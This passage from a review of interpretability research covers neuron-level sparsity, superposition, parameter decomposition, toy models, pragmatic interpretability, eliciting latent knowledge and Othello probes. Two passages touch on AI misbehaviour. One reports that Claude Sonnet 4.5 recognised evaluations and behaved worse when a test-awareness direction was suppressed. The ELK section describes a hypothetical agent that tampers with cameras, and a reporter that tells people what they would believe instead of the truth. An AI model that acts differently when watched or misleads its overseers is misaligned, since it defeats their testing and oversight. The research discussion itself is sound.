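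Another experiment tested whether short written descriptions could predict a neuron's behaviour. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, since a description that is much too broad would pass. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model predicted token by token from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

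### What a neuron writes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons by their outputs. A neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector, so they used a technique for reading such vectors as concepts to interpret what it contributes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

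In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron has the same output vector for every input, even if the features that share it rarely occur together. So if neurons in language models worked like the shared ones in the absolute-value network, which write to both features' outputs at once, their output vectors should often contain an unrelated second concept. The result is evidence that they don't work this way, provided that the technique would detect the second concept. It might miss a vector with small components along hundreds of concepts.

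They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts turned out to depend on many neurons, and it usually took changes to a large number of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. (A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, uses neurons to audit models.)

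A fact spread over readable neurons is difficult for both sides because, as with the red circle, whether the layer is in superposition depends on whether combinations of properties count as features. For example, a layer could represent individual ships by combining neurons for broader properties, such as passenger ships, wrecks and the 1910s. Each neuron would represent one property, but the layer could distinguish more ships than it has neurons. The layer would be in superposition if each ship counted as a feature, even though none of its neurons would be polysemantic, but not if only the broader properties counted.

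One neuron in the small transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied may represent a single coarse concept, "text that isn't in English". It was the neuron closest to their Arabic-script latent, and it looked polysemantic in 2023 because it responded to several non-English languages. On Cammarata's account, a model with only 512 neurons would need coarse concepts.

### Circuits made of neurons

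Part of the older case against using neurons as units of analysis came from a poor comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier circuit studies compared SAE latents with the MLP layer's output. That output is the neurons' activations after multiplication by another matrix, and its coordinates are those of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues instead measured the activations before that multiplication.

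Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The team used 300 pairs of such sentences to rank neurons by how much each contributed to the preference, and kept only the highest-ranked ones. They replaced the activations of all the others with their averages and checked 40 new pairs. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the original preference that survives:

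(preference with the circuit − preference with no neurons) / (preference with the full model − preference with no neurons)

Circuits built from neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than those built from MLP outputs. A better ranking method closed the remaining gap with SAEs. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing just those neurons nearly eliminated the preference. The SAE circuits were no smaller, and they included an error term for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

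This removes one argument for SAEs, but it is only indirect evidence about polysemantic neurons. A neuron that helps with verb agreement could also do many unrelated things on other text, and the test would not show it. Another experiment used questions that require the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step, and changing them changed the answer. This weakens the claim that neurons are meaningless on their own, but the experiment covered only one kind of question.

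### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense, meaning without experts. For each model they found the smallest number of neurons per token that keeps the rise in loss within 2.9%. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

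| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even the lower share is nearly three times the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Some of the difference arises because their figure excludes a shared expert that processes every token, which they left intact. With this expert included, inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% if all neurons are ranked together.

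The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. It determines which tokens each expert receives, so if an expert receives mostly computer code, its neurons will seem to specialise in code. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router. They have not yet run this check on the model from the Goodfire study, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

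These results limit the claim that neurons make large models easy to read. A complete account of one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model would have to cover 286,000 neurons, even if each had only one function. But the study doesn't show that those neurons have several functions. Growth in their number isn't evidence for superposition either, because a larger model can make finer distinctions, and its loss is usually lower, so a 2.9% rise in loss is a smaller absolute increase. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% estimate separately by labelling neurons.

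In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results are based on, and whether the results would hold for patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, jailbreaks, and glitch tokens (odd strings that provoke strange behaviour). The choice of text is especially important under the superposition hypothesis, which predicts interference mainly on inputs that combine features that rarely occur together. Average loss on ordinary text is therefore a poor way to detect that interference.

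### What counts as one job

Whether a neuron has one function depends partly on who describes it and how. The John neuron has two unrelated functions when described by its inputs but only one when described by its output. One of Cammarata's neurons responds to the *Titanic*. An automated tool assigned it other, unrelated functions as well, but on inspection the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

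What a neuron appears to respond to also depends on the activation threshold. If we include weaker activations, the *Titanic* neuron also responds to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump also responds to MAGA hats and to people around him. Cammarata says that lower thresholds usually add related things rather than arbitrary ones. He also says that, judging by strong activations, about 97% of neurons in the small samples he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. He attaches little importance to the exact score and added one only because early readers wanted a number.

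The definition of a neuron's job is loose enough that people can apply it differently and count many apparent exceptions as part of the job. "Adds the token John" is a good description of a neuron near the end of the model, where the next word is selected, but a poor one for someone who wants to know when the model is representing the Bible. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the label "polysemantic" depends on what one accepts as a single concept. Their prediction tests are therefore more informative than the percentages, because a vague description will predict a neuron's token-by-token activity badly, however lenient the judge is.

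### The residual stream and parameter decomposition

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer, but not in its MLP neurons. This division would reconcile many of the findings above. Her claim is about networks near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need compression anywhere.

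Linsefors argues first that superposition throughout a network would create too much interference. Errors from one layer become inputs to the next, which is why Hänni and colleagues needed extra error-correcting layers in their design. She thinks that such correction probably uses more resources than it saves. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. In a model with four layers of 3,072 neurons each and a 768-dimensional stream, 12,288 neurons write into the stream, or 16 for every dimension.

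Her remaining argument comes from parameter decomposition, which breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study that Linsefors co-wrote, applied it to a model of exactly this shape, with 67 million parameters. The method writes each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

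W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures how far the input points along its V and writes that amount along its U. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle find mechanisms that overlap.

Another network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token. Training favours decompositions in which few subcomponents are important at a time. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unimportant subcomponents is wholly or partly switched off. To enforce this, training uses an adversarial search for the combinations that change the output most. For instance, if two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output intact but removing only one does not, so both count as important.

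The researchers made 38,912 subcomponents available for the model's 24 matrices, but training used only 9,972. On average, 205 were important for a given token. The method did not use more subcomponents when more were available, whereas transcoders kept adding latents as their dictionaries grew. Linsefors notes that the MLP layers have fewer subcomponents than neurons. Even the total across all the matrices, including those in the attention layers, is smaller than the number of MLP neurons, which is 12,288. If neurons were computing many more features than there are neurons, one would expect more subcomponents than neurons.

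The count could be too low, however. Two subcomponents that read the same direction add up to something that still looks like one:

U₁Vᵀ + U₂Vᵀ = (U₁ + U₂)Vᵀ

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network that runs 64 circuits through layers of only 21 neurons. The circuits come in groups of eight that share their source or target neurons, and each group adds up to a single piece. Without a further penalty, nothing in the method would favour using more than eight subcomponents. Because eight is fewer than 21, Linsefors's comparison would then indicate no superposition, even though the network computes about three times as many circuits as it has neurons. The researchers added a penalty that favours splitting such pieces after they saw signs that some decompositions had merged unrelated computations. These usually came in pairs, one for positive readings and one for negative, like the two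 poles of a neuron.

The decomposition also leaves out much of what the model does. With unimportant subcomponents switched off or randomly weakened, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 8–27% of its training, depending on the method. The missing mechanisms may include rare ones, and superposition should be most common for rare features. It is also unclear whether this model was short of neurons, since its second layer has 3,072 neurons but used only 848 subcomponents for all its matrices. If that is typical, it still weakens the original inference, because real MLP layers would not have the scarcity that produced superposition in the toy models.

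### Where the findings conflict

The toy-model evidence for superposition was stronger for the residual stream than for neurons, because the 2022 storage model resembles the residual stream and Elhage and colleagues had to add neurons in separate experiments. Evidence that MLP neurons are interpretable is therefore compatible with everything the storage model showed about overlapping directions in a narrow space.

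It is also compatible with SAEs trained on the residual stream, as most SAEs for large models are, and with the interference weights that *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies in a one-layer transformer. Such weights could exist even if every neuron had only one function, because thousands of neurons would still write to the same few dimensions. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's CTO, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need separate tools for the residual stream, the MLP layers and attention, and considers the MLP layers fairly tractable already.

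Researchers disagree about how many functions individual neurons have. Turner and colleagues still say that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context, and give this as the first obstacle to reading a model's weights. Tigges and colleagues found one dominant mode in most of the neurons they studied, and Shone and Dunlap rarely found two unrelated concepts in what a neuron writes. These claims concern the same part of a transformer, and they can't all be true of the same neurons under the same definition of a feature. For the large models tested in 2026, the evidence favours the view that most neurons have few functions. Superposition therefore no longer looks like the main reason that neurons are hard to read, although it may account for the minority with unrelated functions and for neurons with unrelated poles.

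## What a toy-model experiment can and cannot establish

Results from toy networks now seem to be weaker evidence about the neurons of large models than they did in 2022. Scientists in other fields also learn from models they know to be false, and philosophers have studied what such models can prove.

### Could and does

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) defines a toy model as an extremely simple and strongly idealised model of a phenomenon. One of its main examples is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of agents at random on a grid and let an agent move if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The grid soon separated into blocks of the same kind, although the rule allowed agents to stay in mixed areas.

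Schelling's model refutes the claim that segregation requires strongly racist attitudes, because one counterexample is enough. It does not explain why Chicago is segregated, because it leaves out income and education and starts from a random arrangement of people, which Chicago never had. Reutlinger and colleagues call this a how-possibly explanation, which identifies factors that could produce a phenomenon. A how-actually explanation identifies the factors that did produce it, so its assumptions must be at least approximately true.

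A toy model can give a how-actually explanation if a well-confirmed theory covers what the model leaves out. A model of the solar system with only the Sun and the Earth gets the orbit slightly wrong, but we can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets. Schelling's model and the toy model of superposition have no such theory behind them. For superposition, no established theory predicts how the results would change if the inputs were sentences and the features were those a language model learns.

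The toy network has one advantage over Schelling's grid because it is a real neural network, with weights learned through training, whereas his agents only stand in for people. The experiment therefore proves that superposition occurs in some neural networks. But Elhage and colleagues idealised the data and the task, and they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Another toy model can demonstrate the opposite possibility. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer describe toy networks with enough neurons to avoid polysemantic neurons entirely. They initialised and trained these networks in a way that gave each neuron a single feature, and at least in some limits this did not seem to reduce performance. Both results are sound explanations of how a network could behave, but only measurements on a real network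 can show which one applies to it.

*It's not a game* (Nguyen, 2019) argues that a highly idealised model can be as accurate as a complex one because it gives up precision for generality. On this view, we should read the toy model as a general claim that features are more likely to share dimensions when they are rare and unimportant, rather than as a prediction that real features start to do so at p = 4/7. The general claim may well be true of language models, but researchers still have to test it on them. *Talk about toy models* argues that a toy model can serve an important purpose without representing anything. Artificial data with known features can be useful in this way, since they can expose a faulty method even if they look nothing like language.

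### What the experimenters put in

The data in "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) was generated from a fixed list of mostly rare and independent features that outnumbered the network's hidden dimensions, and the loss measured how well the network reconstructed each feature separately. Because the experiment assumed such a list, its results cannot be evidence that language has a fixed list of features, or that the list contains more features than a layer has dimensions.

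The experimenters also chose a linear encoder, h = Wx, which ruled out other ways of saving space. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues give an example of a nonlinear code that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

Here ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down to a whole number. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.82, t = 0.382. The first digit after the decimal point gives x roughly, and the remaining digits give y exactly. With Z = 3, a decoder that estimates x as the midpoint of the third that contains it has a ninth of the squared error of one that always estimates 0.5.

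A network cannot compute the jumps in this formula, but it can approximate them with steep slopes. Even with fairly gentle slopes, the code had a lower error than keeping one number or storing the average. Elhage and colleagues doubted that large models use such codes widely, because the codes are awkward to compute with. Their toy results do not support this doubt, since the toy network could not have learned such a code.

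Choosing the list of features for a toy experiment also determines how many there are, because the experimenter decides whether "red circle" is a feature of its own or a combination of two. This is one of the things researchers are trying to learn about language models.

### What nobody put in

Sharp transitions and arrangements of features in pairs, triangles and pentagons appeared without being built into the set-up. Some of the geometry surprised the researchers even after they had noticed its resemblance to the Thomson problem. In that problem, the best arrangement of five electrons on a sphere is two three-sided pyramids joined at the base. Five features arranged this way in three dimensions have an average dimensionality of 3/5, but the measured values clustered at 2/3 and 1/2. This is because the shape consists of a triangle in a plane, whose three features each have a dimensionality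 of 2/3, and a pair of opposites at right angles to it, whose two features each have 1/2.

Training also proceeded in an unexpected order. In one experiment, six features formed two sets of three, and the features in each set always occurred together. With three hidden dimensions, the network first learned roughly what PCA would find and then moved through distinct stages, each visible in the loss curve. It tended to end with the six features at the corners of an octahedron, with features from different sets at opposite corners.

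These discoveries show that the experiment did more than reproduce its own assumptions. But the most surprising results, the geometry and the training jumps, were also the ones that Elhage and colleagues trusted least as a guide to real networks, including language models. Superposition itself was less surprising, because compressed sensing had already made it plausible.

A toy model can be a good starting point for a more realistic one. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of incomes in which randomly chosen pairs of agents pool all their money and split it at random. When researchers later let the agents save part of their money, the model matched real income data more closely. Similarly, later versions of the toy model of superposition, with correlated features, came closer to the structures found in language models. This approach has a limit, because a model that includes everything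 relevant becomes as hard to understand as the thing it represents.

### Whether anyone needed the toy model

The central idea of sparse autoencoders predates the toy model. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding on photographs of natural scenes in 1996, Arora and colleagues later applied it to word vectors, and Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to transformers in 2021. Elhage and colleagues cited earlier work of this kind. They presented dictionary learning as one of three options, along with training models without superposition and combining the two. They thought all three looked very difficult for large language models.

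The toy model gave researchers a better reason to try dictionary learning. A sparse description of a network's activations might only be a convenient summary, since text has sparse structure of its own. But the sparse features in the toy network were known to be what it had learned to store, which Elhage and colleagues called "the 'ground truth' of a model". This made it more plausible that dictionary learning would find the variables a network itself uses. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wrote that "Toy Models of Superposition" had inspired their work on sparse autoencoders, so it influenced who tried the method and when.

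The toy model contributed less directly to testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Sharkey's team tested SAEs on sums of random directions, not on a trained toy network, and could have done so without the 2022 paper. Still, the paper helped establish the practice of testing methods on problems with known answers, and such tests later revealed feature absorption.

The paper also gave researchers shared terms, such as "interference" and "features per dimension", for arguing precisely about where superposition occurs. Linsefors, for example, expects it in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. One drawback of the vocabulary was that many researchers called SAE latents "features", which suggested that language models have a list of features like the one in the toy data.

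Dictionary learning had already been applied to transformers a year earlier, so the method did not depend on the toy model. The toy model probably brought the method into use sooner, since the earlier work had not become a major research programme. It is hard to say how much sooner, because interest in language models was also growing quickly at the time.

### The history as a recipe

In February 2026, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues proposed in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* to repeat this success with a different theory, renormalisation, which physicists use to describe a system at different levels of detail. They average out the finest details, adjust the description to compensate, and repeat the process to see which quantities still affect large-scale behaviour. For neural networks, the goal is to guarantee that changing the details left out of a description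 can alter a chosen behaviour by no more than a stated amount.

Greenspan and colleagues attribute the earlier success to five things: a close connection between theory and experiment, ideas borrowed from other fields, fast iteration, clear goals, and a focus on tools that work on large models. They say that SAEs entered mainstream use less than a year after the toy model. This slightly understates the gap, since the papers by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues came out about a year after it.

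They acknowledge that the linear representation hypothesis is approximate, that the word "feature" is ambiguous, and that SAEs trained in different ways can give different decompositions. But they describe the original hypothesis as "empirically verified in a toy setting" before others scaled it up, and a toy setting can only verify that the mechanism is possible. The recipe goes from the toy model to the tool without a step for checking the toy model's assumptions in a real network. The recent findings about neurons suggest that such a step would have been worthwhile.

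One success is also weak evidence for a recipe, because failed projects may have had the same five ingredients. The renormalisation proposal includes a check that could work on real models. Researchers would disturb the directions that a description treats as irrelevant and measure whether the model's behaviour changes by more than the stated amount. This would test typical disturbances well, but it could not by itself provide the worst-case guarantee in the paper's title.

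### Starting from tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew nearly the opposite lesson, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in late 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task to stand in for it (a proxy task), and tries the simplest methods first.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a complete theory of the model's units, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than a simple steering vector. Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, uses the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*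 to argue for measuring interpretability by what it achieves on concrete tasks.

The team's own experience with SAEs was another reason for the change. It had spent much of 2024 on them, often measuring progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. In hindsight, the team could not say what a somewhat lower reconstruction error meant for the original goal of making activations interpretable. It learned more by testing whether SAE probes would generalise better than ordinary ones, which they mostly did not. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

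*A Pragmatic Vision* does not count toy models among its "robustly useful" settings, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that do not occur in advanced models. It accepts that toy projects can be valuable but holds them to a higher standard. It also names superposition, in both storage and computation, as a topic that has stayed relevant for years and across architectures. Toy-model experiments did much to draw researchers' attention to superposition.

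A commenter on the post objected that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs around their uses, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would be used. The team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the greatest successes, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises the worry that if interpretability methods must beat easier methods that ignore a model's internals, researchers will keep whatever work improves the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

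The worry is reasonable, but the team defines a proxy task more broadly than the criticism implies. When a project aims at understanding, the task can be to make a prediction that might fail and then test it. A toy-model project could meet this standard by predicting something about a real network. The 2022 paper mostly compared its results with patterns researchers already knew.

### Superposition and feature as concepts

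A concept works if researchers agree on when it applies, can measure it, and can use it to make predictions that could fail and to decide what to do next.

In a toy network, researchers can largely agree on whether superposition is present and can measure it, because anyone with the weights and the list of features can apply the 2022 definition and calculate each feature's dimensionality. Some disagreement remains because Shi and colleagues use a different criterion for superposition. Both tasks are harder in a language model because they require a list of the model's features, which nobody has.

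The superposition hypothesis makes testable predictions, and some have failed. In the toy networks, features that occurred together still overlapped with features from other contexts, contrary to the simplest version of the hypothesis. In large models, most neurons seem less mixed than researchers had expected. A defender could reply that the layers containing these neurons have enough of them to represent their features without superposition. Evidence for that reply would require a way to count the features.

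Superposition implies that researchers should look for more directions than there are dimensions. This is still sensible for the residual stream, but for MLP layers it may have led them to give up on neurons too early.

Researchers agree less on what "feature" means. Greenspan and colleagues point out that the word is used both for a property of the data and for the part of a model that represents it. Their own approach suggests one way to reduce the disagreement. As a dictionary grows, a latent that represents scientists may split into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. If features exist only relative to a level of detail, two people could agree on them once they had agreed on the level. Researchers also need to decide what counts as a feature before they can say how many a layer has, although they can already measure how strongly a direction is active.

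The idea that features are directions has nevertheless passed at least one real test. Researchers trained a transformer to predict legal moves in Othello and found that a nonlinear probe could read the board from its activations but linear probes could not, which looked like strong evidence against linear representation. Olah suggested that the model might be using different features, a suggestion Nanda regards as an informal prediction made before the test.

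Nanda then found that linear probes worked if they were trained to classify pieces as "mine" or "opponent's" instead of black or white. The model predicts moves for both players, so "mine" means black on some turns and white on others. Let m be +1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let s be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The colour is then m × s, with +1 for black. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and no weighted sum of m and s equals their product. When Nanda edited the model's activations along the new directions to change the board they represented, the model predicted moves that were legal on the changed board.

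The prediction was loose, because many sets of features could have confirmed it. But the set that Nanda found was simple, and changing it had the expected effect on the model's moves. A practical lesson for researchers is to try another description of the features when a linear probe fails. They would have to decide in advance how many descriptions to try, because otherwise they could use this method to save the hypothesis from any result.

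## Whether features help to identify a model's ontology

Researchers could test their descriptions of the Othello model's features because they knew where every disc was. With a more capable system, people may want to know something they can't observe, such as whether a vault still contains a diamond or only a convincing fake. A model's ontology is the set of objects and states it uses to describe the world, and ontology identification is the problem of finding what in it corresponds to the things people care about.

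### Goals and changing world models

De Blanc (2011) gave an early statement of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He considered an agent whose goal is a utility function, which assigns a value to each state in the agent's ontology. Suppose the goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and the programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer applies to anything in the model. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

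He proposed to resolve it with a function φ that translates each state s of the new model into a state of the old one, or into a mixture of several:

U_new(s) = U_old(φ(s))

To choose φ, de Blanc's program looked for translations that let each model simulate the other. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions, then learns that there are five. The program matched the ends correctly, so the right end kept its value of 1, and it mapped the new middle position about half to each of the two old middle positions. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would have given the new middle position a value of about 0.5, which the programmer may not have wanted. The method also needs a complete table of both models' states, which nobody has for a neural network.

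Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the problem of designing an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it has an exact physical definition, as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. His companion article, *Ontology identification*, describes a system that represents a carbon atom by the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. Programmers could then identify diamond by counting the 6s bound to four other 6s. This method would fail if the system learned nuclear physics and started to represent nuclei with six protons instead. Even deciding whether the heavier isotope carbon-14 counts as carbon would then require judging what the programmers value.

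The article predicts such changes long before a system discovers new physics, because the system only has to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. It also describes a more convenient case, in which the system's model has a natural category for diamond, say number 803,844, in a format that people can read. Programmers could look up the category and check it again whenever the model changed. A complete list of a network's features would be a catalogue of such categories.

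### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies the problem to trained networks. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor network receives camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor would presumably have to represent the tampering, although the footage doesn't show it.

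Christiano and colleagues suggested adding a "reporter", a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and training it on cases where people are confident of the answer. They hoped this would produce a direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into human terms. For instance, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator can look up which point contains the diamond. But training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

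| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber takes it openly | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it after tampering with the camera | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label only the first two situations reliably, and the reporters give the same answers there, so training does not favour the translator over the simulator. If people make mistakes in their labels, training even favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

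Several remedies fail. One is to penalise complicated reporters, because a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But a translator for a very large predictor could be even more complicated, a worry that the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* also raises. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a translator distinguishes situations that look identical on camera. But a dishonest reporter could earn this reward by adding random variation to its answers.

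Another remedy is to favour reporters that read variables the predictor computes early, because the predictor should compute that a theft occurs before it computes the footage. This can fail if a robber first disables the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether it is.

Christiano and colleagues count a training method as a failure if they can describe any plausible case where it would not work. They also use "ontology identification" more narrowly, for predictors that reason with an explicit probabilistic model. The main difficulty there is matching the model's variables to ours. They expect real networks to be messier.

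### An argument from features

The theory of features suggests a way to avoid training a reporter on people's answers. If a network's knowledge consists of features, and a large enough dictionary lists them, people could look for the ones that represent things they care about. They could then read those features directly when they can't check the answer themselves. This would work only if those features keep their meaning in such situations.

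Smith's objection that some knowledge exists only in a network's weights is less serious here than it was for a complete description. Whether the diamond is in the vault changes from one input to the next, so if the predictor uses this fact, its activations must carry it somewhere. But the fact may not have its own variable. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that predicts society using unfamiliar principles that don't refer to what individuals want or believe. One could in theory derive a person's beliefs from those principles, but the beliefs would not appear on a list of the system's features.

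### Black and white, mine and yours

Othello is a good test of this argument because the human ontology of the game is obvious. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, with no information about the board or the rules. Its preferred move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they excluded all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

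In earlier work, linear probes that classified Othello squares as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, while the best nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) measured how much it helps to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead. In that paper's test, always guessing the most likely state of each square would be wrong 38.2% of the time.

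| Probe | Classes | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours". It also reports that a linear probe worked even in a one-layer model.

Nanda and colleagues see the result as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. People had naturally looked for the colours, but in hindsight "mine" and "yours" make sense because the rules are the same for both players. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches: starting with a human concept and looking for the parts of a network that represent it, or starting with the network's parts and working out what each one does. The first colour probes started with a human concept, whereas dictionary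 learning starts with the network's parts, so it could in principle find a variable that nobody had thought of.

But the nonlinear probe had already predicted the colours almost perfectly, so with enough labelled boards, one could tell whether a disc was black without knowing the model's own variable. The linear description mainly made the model easier to understand and edit. When Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single direction to the activations, the model's predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors per position, measured against the changed board, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

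Li and colleagues had found that the predicted moves still fitted the edited boards, even those that no legal game could produce. This is good evidence that the features keep their meaning outside the training data. The researchers could get this evidence because they knew the rules and could calculate which moves should follow from each edit.

Even in Othello, the model's ontology includes more than the board. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear feature for the discs flipped by the latest move, which surprised them because a transformer can't update the board one move at a time. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. It may use simpler rules late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions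 in these positions, so it probably has more than one method. If a vault predictor also had a shortcut, its variable for the diamond might be wrong or incomplete on inputs where the prediction didn't depend on that variable.

A model can also distinguish situations that are the same to people. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) recount a finding by Vafa and colleagues that an Othello model trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. Cao and colleagues conclude that a model may still rely largely on memorised patterns even if probes are accurate and its moves are legal.

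In their own experiments with the model trained on random games, they tried to detect illegal moves without labels, which is closer to the vault problem. They measured how far the model's activations shifted from one move to the next. A randomly chosen illegal move produced a larger shift than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using latents from the best of eight types of SAE instead of the activations raised this to about 75%. The improvement is modest, and picking the best of eight may exaggerate it, but it suggests that a dictionary can make some irregularities easier to detect.

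### Dictionaries for a known board

Board games also let researchers test whether dictionaries contain the right features. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs each on a chess model and an Othello model. They listed 768 facts about the chess board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and 128 about the Othello board.

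One of their measures, coverage, takes the latent that best matches each fact and averages the scores. The score is F1, which combines how often a latent is right when it fires (precision) with how many of the true cases it catches (recall). Their other measure, reconstruction, uses every latent that is at least 95% reliable as a sign of some fact, and checks how much of the board these latents recover together. These are the best results for each method:

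| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The trained models scored far above the random ones, so these tests detect something that the models learned, unlike the readability scores that Heap and colleagues examined. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many latents represent part of a human concept or a combination of several. Suppose a latent fires exactly when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4, and 30% of the positions with a knight on f3 also have a pawn on e4. As a detector for the knight, the latent has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.3, so its F1 is only 0.46. Several such latents together could still reveal nearly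 every knight on f3.

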